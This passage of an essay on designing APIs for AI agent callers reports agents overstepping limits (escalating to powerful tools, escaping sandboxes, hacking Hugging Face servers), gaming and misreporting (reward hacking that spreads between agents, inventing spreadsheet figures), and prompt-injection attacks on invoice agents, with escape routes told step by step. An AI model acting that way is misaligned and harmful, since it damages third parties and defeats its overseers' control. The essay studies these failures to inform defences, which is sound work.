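| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 30.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 42.5 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
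| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

The irrelevant note did not help any model and made two of them significantly worse, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. But the note about privilege often only delayed the choice of a powerful tool. For Qwen3.5-397B, early use fell by 19.3 percentage points, while use after trying all three ordinary tools rose by 15.1. The original measure does not count this later use, even though a second call to an ordinary tool would still have worked. Later use is common for some models. With no note, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of tasks, but it used one at some point in 87.3%.

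Combining the note with the instruction did more to keep agents from using powerful tools at all, probably because the instruction told the agent to retry. Even so, in their best condition, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of their tasks without a powerful tool.

Parkinson and colleagues also tested two models with no tool failures. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of these tasks and Qwen3-30B in 6.1%. When tools did fail, their rates of early use alone were 56.6% and 63.4%. The failures therefore caused most of the escalation in these two models, but the researchers did not run this comparison on the larger ones.

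Models also reacted to failure very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. Llama often called a tool that did not exist. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent tends to keep going after something goes wrong therefore fits some models much better than others. The set-up matters too, since Llama's rate was 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second.

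Both studies used simulated tools and models older than today's best. The privilege notes were also ideal, because their costs perfectly separated ordinary tools from powerful ones. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, most of the benefit remained on the two models they tested. Imperfect labels can therefore still help an operator, but models will also follow wrong labels, so the labels have to come from a source that an attacker cannot edit.

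### Mistakes that spread from one agent to another

A company can often absorb one bad request a day more easily than a hundred in an hour, even if the expected yearly loss is the same. Agents that share their work may make many mistakes at once.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and allowed agents to give up and explain why. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

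When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If each agent in a team of four cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat on the same problem about once in 40,000 problems. But at Vaid's copying rate, once one agent has cheated and the system has accepted it, the chance that the other three all follow is about 83%.

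Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the cheat shows them a method that passes when every honest attempt has failed. A rejected cheat still shows the method. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat helped much more before acceptance than after it. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

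Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

An AI caller's behaviour also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

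Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system. The trick spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages, although some agents objected.

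Unlike scripts, agents learn from one another's successes, but people do too. Vaid's prediction came from research on human conformity, which found that people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval.

If agents copy each other's mistakes, API designers can't safely assume that callers' mistakes are unrelated. Many APIs limit how much each token can do in a given time. If a hundred agents with separate tokens copy the same mistake, each may stay within its limit while the total damage is large. A limit across all callers, like the one in Google's network layer, would catch this. Nobody has yet shown that destructive API calls spread the way cheating on a test does. But a shared log that records a harmful call as successful would give other agents a method and a sign of approval, which Vaid thinks drive copying.

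### People and agents on the same tasks

To test the engineers' reply directly, researchers would give people and agents the same API, permissions and temporary failures, and compare how many harmful calls each group made. There seems to be no published study of this kind. Neither tool-selection study included people, and an engineer with an administrator's account might well use it when the ordinary tool is down.

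The closest studies compare people and agents on office and desktop work. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 tasks to four agent set-ups and to human workers, with three workers per task. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. The time result supports the first item on Railway's list, but the action result goes against the second. The action count is a little unfair to people, since typing a short phrase counted as one human action while an agent could write a whole file in one.

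Some agents also hid their failures. One could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it entered plausible, invented numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another struggled with the company reports its user had supplied and searched the web for other copies. These agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are out of date. However, newer models in the tool-selection studies behaved similarly to the second agent. When they met an obstacle, they used a method the user had not asked for.

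The most useful finding for API design is that people mostly used programs with windows and menus, whereas agents wrote code for almost everything, including visual design. Companies have tended to put confirmations and undo buttons on the screen, where they expect people to make mistakes, and to leave them out of the API, where they expect tested scripts. Railway's 48-hour delay originally followed this pattern. An agent can misjudge a task as a person can, but it often uses the interface designed for scripts.

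*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30 desktop tasks performed by 16 people and two agents. The standard agent nearly always ended with the same goal as most people. But the agents made fewer corrections and often left out side tasks such as looking for help or closing extra windows. This is some support for Abdelwahab's view that people stop and ask for help while agents keep going. However, the standard agent checked its work more often than sighted users did, and in Wang and colleagues' study one agent, Manus, stood out for asking its user for confirmation. Neither study examined what happens after a serious mistake.

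An on-screen safeguard may work differently for an agent than for a person, because a confirmation box protects against a hasty click only if the caller reads it. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports that people handle pop-up dialogs well, while agents that see only screenshots sometimes ignore a permission prompt or type into the wrong dialog.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

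Agents differ from other callers in speed and volume only by degree. They work faster than people, but APIs have had fast callers for a long time. Atlassian's script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes without any AI. Speed undermines the assumption that somebody will notice a mistake in time to stop it. Anthropic makes a similar point about institutions in general, which rely on "oversight at human speed". Mistakes are even harder to notice when nothing looks wrong, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an agent can carry a mistaken picture of the situation through several steps without showing the user the error. Delays and quantity limits address this for any caller, although an operator may need to make them stricter once agents send most of the requests.

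Agents and scripts differ in kind in how they respond to a refusal. After an error, a script does what its author wrote, usually retrying or stopping, so API designers can treat a refusal as a safe result. An agent may read the error message and choose another tool, token or API that the designer of the first API doesn't control. The PocketOS deletion began when a credential did not work. People also look for ways around obstacles, so in this respect an agent is more like an employee than a script, and the insider analogy is most useful here. If a company gives an agent the permissions it used to give a deployment script, the agent can improvise with them.

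Scripts and agents also differ in when their requests are chosen. A programmer writes a script's requests in advance, so colleagues can read and test them before the script runs, whereas an agent chooses its requests while running. A person making requests also decides at the time, but usually knows why. Railway used to run any authenticated request immediately, which made sense as long as a person had chosen it. An agent's operator may have chosen only the task. Review can restore some human judgement, but an Amazon engineer told Fortune that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

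Unlike a person, an agent cannot be sued or dismissed, and neither can a script. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe accountability as a relationship in which somebody must answer to a body that can question them, judge what they did and require a correction. A log can provide evidence for that process but cannot replace it. Of the 63 research papers and other public documents about agents that they examined, 40 clearly explained how agents get access to tools, but only two explained how to recover from a harmful action, and one how to challenge it. Companies may have better procedures that they keep private.

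When a script does damage, an investigator can usually find the person who wrote the harmful line or chose to run the script. An AI agent's operator may be legally responsible for damage without ever having considered the action that caused it. The owner of an API can therefore no longer assume that a person decided on a specific action, such as a deletion, because the request carried a valid token.

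## Can permissions be written that allow the task and nothing more?

If a valid token no longer shows that a person chose the action, what the token permits matters more. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight design principles for shared computers. One is least privilege, which limits the damage from an accident, an error or an attack. Another is fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it.

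*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) expresses the idea in sets. Let T be the operations a task needs, and A(F) the operations a grant of permissions F allows. The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F). Ideally A(F) would equal T, because a mistaken or hijacked caller can use anything in A(F) that the task does not need. PocketOS created its token to edit domains, so T was small, but A(F) covered nearly everything in the account.

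For an ordinary program, T stays much the same from day to day. The developer of a phone app builds it for a fixed set of tasks and picks permissions from a list that the phone's operating system provides. Anyone with the app's code can check whether the app needs those permissions.

### An agent's task arrives in a sentence

An agent has no such code to check. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745, write in the comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request.

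If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change. The operator could clear the agent's context and derive a new policy from the new request, which is safe but discards useful information. Or the operator could amend the old policy while the context still holds text from the GitLab page, some of which an attacker may have written. The agent may find that issue 745 depends on another issue, and that a good summary needs both. A planted instruction to open another issue would look much the same. Christodorescu and colleagues would separate the two cases by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

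Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a fixed set of permissions is fairly easy to express, but that letting running programs request changes makes a system much more complex. Withdrawing access is also difficult. If an owner realises that a file in use contains sensitive data, letting the reader finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the reader off may severely disrupt the work.

Surapani and colleagues list five places where an operator has to apply least privilege to an agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen, the values in the call, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. An operator can get four of these right and still allow far more than the task needs at the fifth.

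### One invoice task, four ways to permit it

Surapani and colleagues trace an attack on an agent whose user has asked it to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text requesting a payment. The main agent hands this request to a finance agent without telling it that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Suppose the user also wants the agent to email the summary to Dana, the finance manager, so the task involves one legitimate kind of sending.

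The simplest method is a fixed role, such as an "accounts assistant" that can read the inbox, send email and make payments. The role includes payments because the same agent pays suppliers on other days, so the planted payment succeeds. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, says companies typically give an agent credentials for every tool its role might need, whatever its current task. Microsoft's *Least Privilege for AI Agents Identity Access and Tool Binding* (2026) favours narrow roles and a managed identity for each agent. It warns that a wrong permission may do more harm than in a traditional service account because an agent can work across several systems in one task. The administrator could add a read-only role for summaries, but a company that creates a role for every task is in effect writing task-specific policies. Roles work better as an upper limit,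 which is how Noyan uses them, with a classifier that narrows the permissions to the current task.

A token issued for a single task lets the agent read and send email for an hour but not make payments. The planted payment fails, but a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger would succeed, because an ordinary OAuth permission covers a type of operation, such as sending email, without restricting the recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system called PAuth, which limits a permission to a specific operation with specific values, so the agent could email only Dana.

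MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) describe in *MiniScope*, works with the permissions that services already offer and calculates the smallest sufficient set. The agent first submits a plan of the API calls it wants to make. For each call i, the service's documentation gives a set Sᵢ of permissions, any one of which would allow it. MiniScope assigns each permission v a cost, equal to the number of API methods it opens up, and then solves:

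minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, such that Σ xᵥ over the permissions in Sᵢ is at least 1 for every call i.

Here xᵥ is 1 if MiniScope requests the permission and 0 if it does not. Choosing the narrowest permission for each call may give a worse answer, because one permission can cover several calls and, for many calls, more than one permission would work. This is true of 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar. The user can grant the selected permissions once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them. MiniScope keeps the real credential and checks every call. On the invoice task, the planted payment would need a permission outside the plan, so the user would see a new request.

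A token can also remain valid after the agent no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over the whole task. If the agent has an hour-long token and sends its summary after ten minutes, it can still read the inbox for another fifty, even though every call it made was correctly authorised.

A third method has a model write the policy and ordinary code enforce it. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model sees the user's request before the agent has read any email. It writes rules such as "allow the email-reading tool for this week's invoices" and "allow sending if the recipient is Dana". Code compares every call with these rules and blocks any call that matches none of them.

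As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. Progent adopts it if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once, determines which case applies, so planted text cannot pass off a policy that adds permissions as one that only removes them.

Suppose Dana emails to ask for a copy of the summary on Slack. Her request and the planted payment request both arrive by email, and both need a wider policy. Progent stops at both but cannot distinguish the legitimate one, so the approver has to decide. At present, an agent usually discovers the limit only when a call fails, and many agents then try a more powerful tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes having the agent consider privilege earlier, while it plans.

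The fourth method narrows permissions as agents delegate, which addresses the step at which the invoice attack succeeded. In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), each agent holds a grant that names the holder, a purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations and destinations it may use, and how many further levels of delegation it allows. An agent that delegates can remove entries from these lists but not add any. The main agent could give a summarising agent the invoices and a single destination, the reply to the user. The summarising agent could not then make a payment or create a helper that could. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working, including that of a helper still waiting in a queue.

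This applies Gallo's rule that permissions never grow, but it depends on the first grant. If the firm's template for invoice work includes payments, the main agent can make payments or pass that permission on. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) combines delegation with a generated policy in a system for coding agents. The host software turns a prediction of what the task needs into an upper limit on permissions for all sub-agents, before any text from the code repository can influence it.

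### What the tests found

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo benchmark | 39.9% → 1.0% | About as many completed as before |
| Progent, ASB benchmark | 70.3% → 3.9% | About as many completed as before |
| DelegateGuard, scripted agents | 73% → 20% | All completed |
| DelegateGuard, agents running Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% → 20% | All completed |
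| PAuth, its designers' benchmark | None with PAuth | All permitted |
| MiniScope | No attack test | No completion test |

These figures cannot rank the systems, because the attacks, tasks and models differ.

The Progent results come from the May 2026 version, in which GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate is impressive under that setting, but the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it, because any expansion the solver flagged was accepted. The result shows that the model usually wrote a good policy. Without any updates, the first policy brought attacks down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and the extra work was modest because only 6% of updates were expansions. Most of the failures on ASB involved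 attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that planted text might lead Progent's update step to relax its own rules. Progent's May version requires approval for such a change, though a careless approver can still let it through. Progent also adds less protection for models that already resist injection. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

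DelegateGuard's remaining leaks all came from code review, one of the test's five kinds of work, where the agent's proper output is a comment that outsiders can read. A plain list of permitted destinations did equally well in the scripted test. In ten further attacks, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten, and DelegateGuard blocked them all.

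PAuth's perfect scores deserve some caution because its designers also built the benchmark. Surapani and colleagues note that it can be unclear which operations a request covers, and that a manipulated prompt may result in a request for too many.

When Zhu and colleagues asked five models to choose permissions for tasks across several applications, the models' choices allowed between 1.12 and 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's. Products on the market had similar surpluses. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and the extra methods included changing and deleting emails, although its access was described as read-only. MiniScope slowed agents by 1–6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. Users who have to confirm 60% of requests may well stop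 reading what they approve.

### "Least" can have several answers

A task may have no single smallest grant that is sufficient for it. One grant is smaller than another if the other allows everything it does and more. But two sufficient grants may each allow something the other does not, and then neither is smaller. Xu looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Among tasks built from Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's business services, 29.8% to 33.3% had two or more such minimal grants, depending on the type of authorisation. For tasks built from Google's APIs, the share was 3.2%.

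An agent can have either of two minimal grants to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. An operator who fears deletion should prefer the read-only grant, while one who fears leaks should prefer the narrower grant. A solver that minimizes the number of operations would choose the first grant regardless of which risk concerns the operator more.

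Microsoft's own privilege levels do not help much with these choices, because they are equal for 67.4% and 74.4% of such pairs in the two main types of authorisation. Six leading models, choosing from lists of minimal and larger grants, picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which were the number of operations, the number that write data, the number of services and the administrative powers. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates don't measure how often working agents face this choice. Xu's suggestion that systems show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant still seems sensible, since the right answer depends on which loss the operator minds more.

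### Nobody can prove that the policy matches the request

Code can prove that a call obeys a policy, but not that the policy expresses what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the second task as an open research problem. A request in ordinary language matches a formal policy if the two agree, in every situation the system can reach, on which actions to allow. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous. An automatic judge would first have to interpret the request, so its verdict could only be probable.

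Suppose the user writes, "Pay the usual suppliers, but ask me if anything looks odd." Before code can enforce this, someone has to specify which suppliers are usual and what counts as odd. The paper calls this problem grounding. A model might take "usual" to mean every supplier paid in the past year, including one the firm dropped after a dispute. The resulting policy is precise, but code that enforces it perfectly will still permit a payment the user would have refused. The user may not have thought about that supplier, in which case they had no exact intention for a proof to match the policy against.

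The paper raises two further questions. The first is whether restricting how the request or the policy can be written could make the comparison reliable enough to be useful. A form with fields for supplier, maximum amount and deadline would remove much of the ambiguity, but the user would then be writing the policy by hand. The second is how to limit the gap between N and P when they cannot match exactly, and how to keep it small as the task changes.

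MiniScope leaves the same gap because it finds the smallest permissions for a plan that an untrusted model wrote. If the plan contains a needless step, the result includes the permissions for that step too. Only the user, at the confirmation step, compares the plan with what they wanted.

The harm from a mismatch varies. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran DelegateGuard with ten faulty set-ups, such as missing data labels or an extra operation in the first grant. Five made no difference, and three blocked all the legitimate work. The other two let through 30 of 45 attacks, and both included an outside destination that someone might have added for convenience. An operator without time to review a whole policy should therefore first check where it lets data and money go. An imperfect policy is also much better than none, because a policy that is wrong about which suppliers are usual can still rule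 out deleting the firm's database.

### Five hundred refunds of $99

Even rules worded exactly as their author intended can fail if they are applied to each call separately. Suppose a shop's API lets support agents refund any amount under $100 without approval. An agent that issues 500 refunds of $99 obeys the rule every time and pays out $49,500.

The shop responds with a daily cap of $1,000 per token. One token can now issue at most ten $99 refunds a day, for a total of $990. But fifty tokens can still issue $49,500 in refunds. In general, n tokens with a cap of C each can move up to n × C, so the cap limits the total only if the number of tokens is also limited.

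A combined cap on all callers would work without any information about them, as in Google's network layer. But if honest refunds come to $40,000 on a normal day, the shop has to set the cap higher, perhaps at $60,000. If the fifty tokens are used first thing in the morning, the shop still pays out the full $49,500, leaving only $10,500 for customers who ask later.

The shop's API can also require every refund to match an order, be no larger than the price, and go back to the card used for the purchase. This is a good repair because an outsider could then collect money only on orders they had paid for. But it would not stop a faulty agent from refunding 500 customers who are owed nothing.

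To limit the fifty tokens to a combined $1,000, the shop has to recognise that the callers using them are acting together, and none of the 500 requests contains that information. If the shop issued all fifty tokens to one company, its records show the connection and it can apply the cap to the company. If the tokens belong to fifty accounts under different names, the shop has to infer a connection from timing, network addresses or similar wording. It will sometimes be wrong, because fifty unconnected support agents issuing refunds the morning after a product recall would look much like a coordinated group, and so would fifty copies of one faulty agent.

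Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of permitted actions is one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses how the permissions held by a company's agents could combine before the agents run, so that the company can find the combinations that need an approval step or a redesign. This analysis could show that fifty agents are jointly able to pay out $49,500, but the company would need monitoring to tell whether they are doing so at a given time.

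### A permitted read followed by a permitted send

Permitted operations of different kinds can also cause harm in combination, as they did when the support agent copied a customer's address into a public reply. The invoice agent may need to read invoices that contain suppliers' bank details, and to email suppliers with questions. Those permissions would also let it email one supplier's bank details to another. Noyan proposes banning dangerous combinations, but a ban on this one would prevent the agent from asking suppliers about any invoice it had read. Information-flow control is more selective because it tracks where the data goes. Either method needs a record of what the agent has already read, which a single API may not have.

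Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that some leaks remain even with a complete record. Their result covers any monitor that bases its decisions on the caller, the stated purpose, the type of data, the operation, the destination and the chain of delegation, but not on a message's content or length. If such a monitor permits a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also permit a secret sent there when those six factors are the same, which is how the leaks in code review happened.

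Checking the content of messages can prevent leaks, but it can also block legitimate work. In the same study, a monitor that blocked every message containing the protected text stopped all the leaks but let only 20% of ordinary tasks finish, because it also blocked messages to people entitled to the information.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder discussed controlling information after its release. Their example was a tax adviser, who has to see a client's income but should not pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They wrote that computer systems able to enforce such a restriction were rare and incomplete.

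They also noted that statistics might reveal data that a person cannot access directly. Suppose a payroll tool gives only totals for groups of five or more people. A caller who asks for the total for ten people, and then for nine of them, can subtract to get the tenth person's salary. Surapani and colleagues see a similar risk in an assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts, and so infers a relationship that no single source disclosed. However, database defences such as adding random noise to answers do not transfer directly to an agent that reasons over many kinds of text. Restricting the agent's sources would reduce the risk, but people usually want such an assistant because it combines them.

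### The same call for a good or a bad purpose

Sending an email can be harmless or harmful, depending on the task. Shi and colleagues note that it is legitimate when the user has asked the agent to email Alice an update, but may be an attacker's way of getting data out when the user has asked only for a summary of unread messages. A policy written for each task can allow the email in the first case and block it in the second.

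Permissions cannot separate a correct payment from a wrong one when both use the same API request. Suppose an invoice agent may pay approved suppliers up to $5,000, and an approved supplier sends an invoice for $4,800. The firm owes the money if the goods arrived; otherwise the invoice is an error or a fraud. The agent sends the same payment request in both cases. The firm can partly address this by having the API check for a matching delivery record. That works for goods that a warehouse scans on arrival, but less well for a consultant's advice.

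An attacker may write a product description that persuades a purchasing agent to choose the attacker's product over equally valid options. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent such attacks, because the task requires every call the agent makes.

DelegateGuard includes a purpose in every grant, as a label such as "contract summary". In the tests, agents that tried to exploit these labels gained nothing, because their data and destinations stayed the same. But the monitor only compares one label with another and cannot observe why an agent is trying to send a message or make a payment.

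### Which limits an interface can express

An API can enforce a limit by itself if the limit depends only on the request and on records the API's owner keeps. Other limits depend on the caller's task, purpose, earlier actions elsewhere or connections with other callers.

| Limit | What the check needs | Can the API supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit domains but never delete volumes | The operation | Yes |
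| Refund less than $100, to the card that paid | The values in the request and the order records | Yes |
| Refund at most $1,000 a day per token, or $60,000 in all | A running total | Yes |
| Do only what this task requires | The user's request and an interpretation of it | No |
| Refund at most $1,000 a day among callers acting together | Which tokens belong together | Only if the API's owner issued them to one known party |
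| Send nothing outside after reading bank details | What the caller has read, perhaps through other APIs | Only if both operations use the same API |
| Pay only what the firm owes | The reason for the payment | Only if a record such as a delivery note settles it |

An operator can often give the API information it lacks by issuing a token that names the task, the company responsible and the agent that delegated the work. The API can then enforce limits on all three, but its checks are only as reliable as the party that put those facts into the token.

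Very little of this information is about the model's character, so an operator can supply most of it without first deciding whether to trust the model.

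## Does a repaired interface hold against a persistent and capable caller?

A limit works only as long as the software that enforces it does. Narrow tokens, delays and caps can stop an agent that makes a mistake and then gives up, but one that keeps trying and is skilled at finding software flaws may get past the check itself. Agents at OpenAI did this repeatedly between May and July 2026. Partway through, OpenAI repaired the service they were using and blocked the route it meant to block, but the agents found another within two days.

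### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. The company had been using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential. Artifactory itself could reach the internet, since its job is to fetch packages.

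OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these evaluations to find out the most that the models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block hacking requests in OpenAI's products, the usual instructions to stay within bounds, or the second model that reviews risky actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble were not running either. The incident therefore tested the sandbox with most of the safeguards on the caller removed.

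The trouble began in ordinary training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. It attacked Artifactory to try to get them, but failed. Four days later another agent, which lacked a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. The shared credential let them write there, so they did not have to hack anything. On 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later they made themselves Artifactory administrators.

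An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to the right evaluation, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

OpenAI intervened after the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. On 5 and 6 July it took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, according to OpenAI's log, an agent was on the public internet again through Artifactory. Later that day the agents had a new message board, which they had built by a different method.

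JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises the response, saying that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. Even if that is true, it means only that no known flaw remained unpatched.

The agents then turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred it might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user tokens exposed in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July agents combined such tokens with flaws in Hugging Face's systems and ran code on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose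 agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July while investigating an alert about its own network, which agents had also attacked.

OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the sandboxes, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the model that had driven most of the attack. Because it removed the interface and the caller within days of each other, nobody can tell from what followed which removal mattered more.

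### Why the agents kept looking

The July repair closed one route, but agents that could neither solve their task nor give up still had the same reason to look for another, and a lot of time to do it. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other (93 ÷ 198 compared with 7 ÷ 700). Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

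Training had made this worse. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, especially when their intended tools were missing or broken, and that some had been rewarded for it. This resembles the tool-selection experiments, in which failed calls led models to choose more powerful tools. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board was in use, so rebuilding Artifactory deleted the old messages but could not remove what the model had learned.

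Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board, but one agent was enough to start the attack. When it began, 533 agents had been active on the board for some hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. Some other agents refused. The recorded reasoning of the agents that joined shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

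The attack was also pointless. By then the agents could already work out the strings they had to submit, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked, but OpenAI's version of the evaluation didn't have one.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. OpenAI says the rate "can drop" more than a hundredfold when the bare research set-up is replaced with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. This is the incident's best evidence for measures on the caller, because OpenAI achieved the reduction by changing how it ran the model. However, the result is preliminary, and "can drop" may describe the best case. OpenAI also attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to the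 set-up of Codex, its coding tool, in another.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the figure. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with the company on a scope that did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. Fortune asks in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) why OpenAI gave them only six days on site and no access to the main model.

Even if the hundredfold figure is right, it helps only those who run the agent, because an API's owner can't control the instructions a stranger gives to a model. In late July, experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected openly available models to match this attack within months, and one called removing such a model's guardrails "trivial".

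### An old failure or a new threat

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, describes the incident as an ordinary isolation failure. OpenAI put its agents in separate sandboxes but connected them all to one service that could store files and reach the internet. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume an attacker will eventually break out, so they limit the damage in advance. Horatau, a security engineer, thinks OpenAI did not. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also describes the lessons as old and only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

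Horatau's account explains how the agents got out in May and why they needed no flaw to set up a message board, but not why agents with harmless assignments attacked anything. The first known attempt to break through Artifactory came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet. A company would build a sandbox fit for hostile code around that work only if it already suspected that the agent might act like hostile code, which is a judgement about the caller. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during testing.

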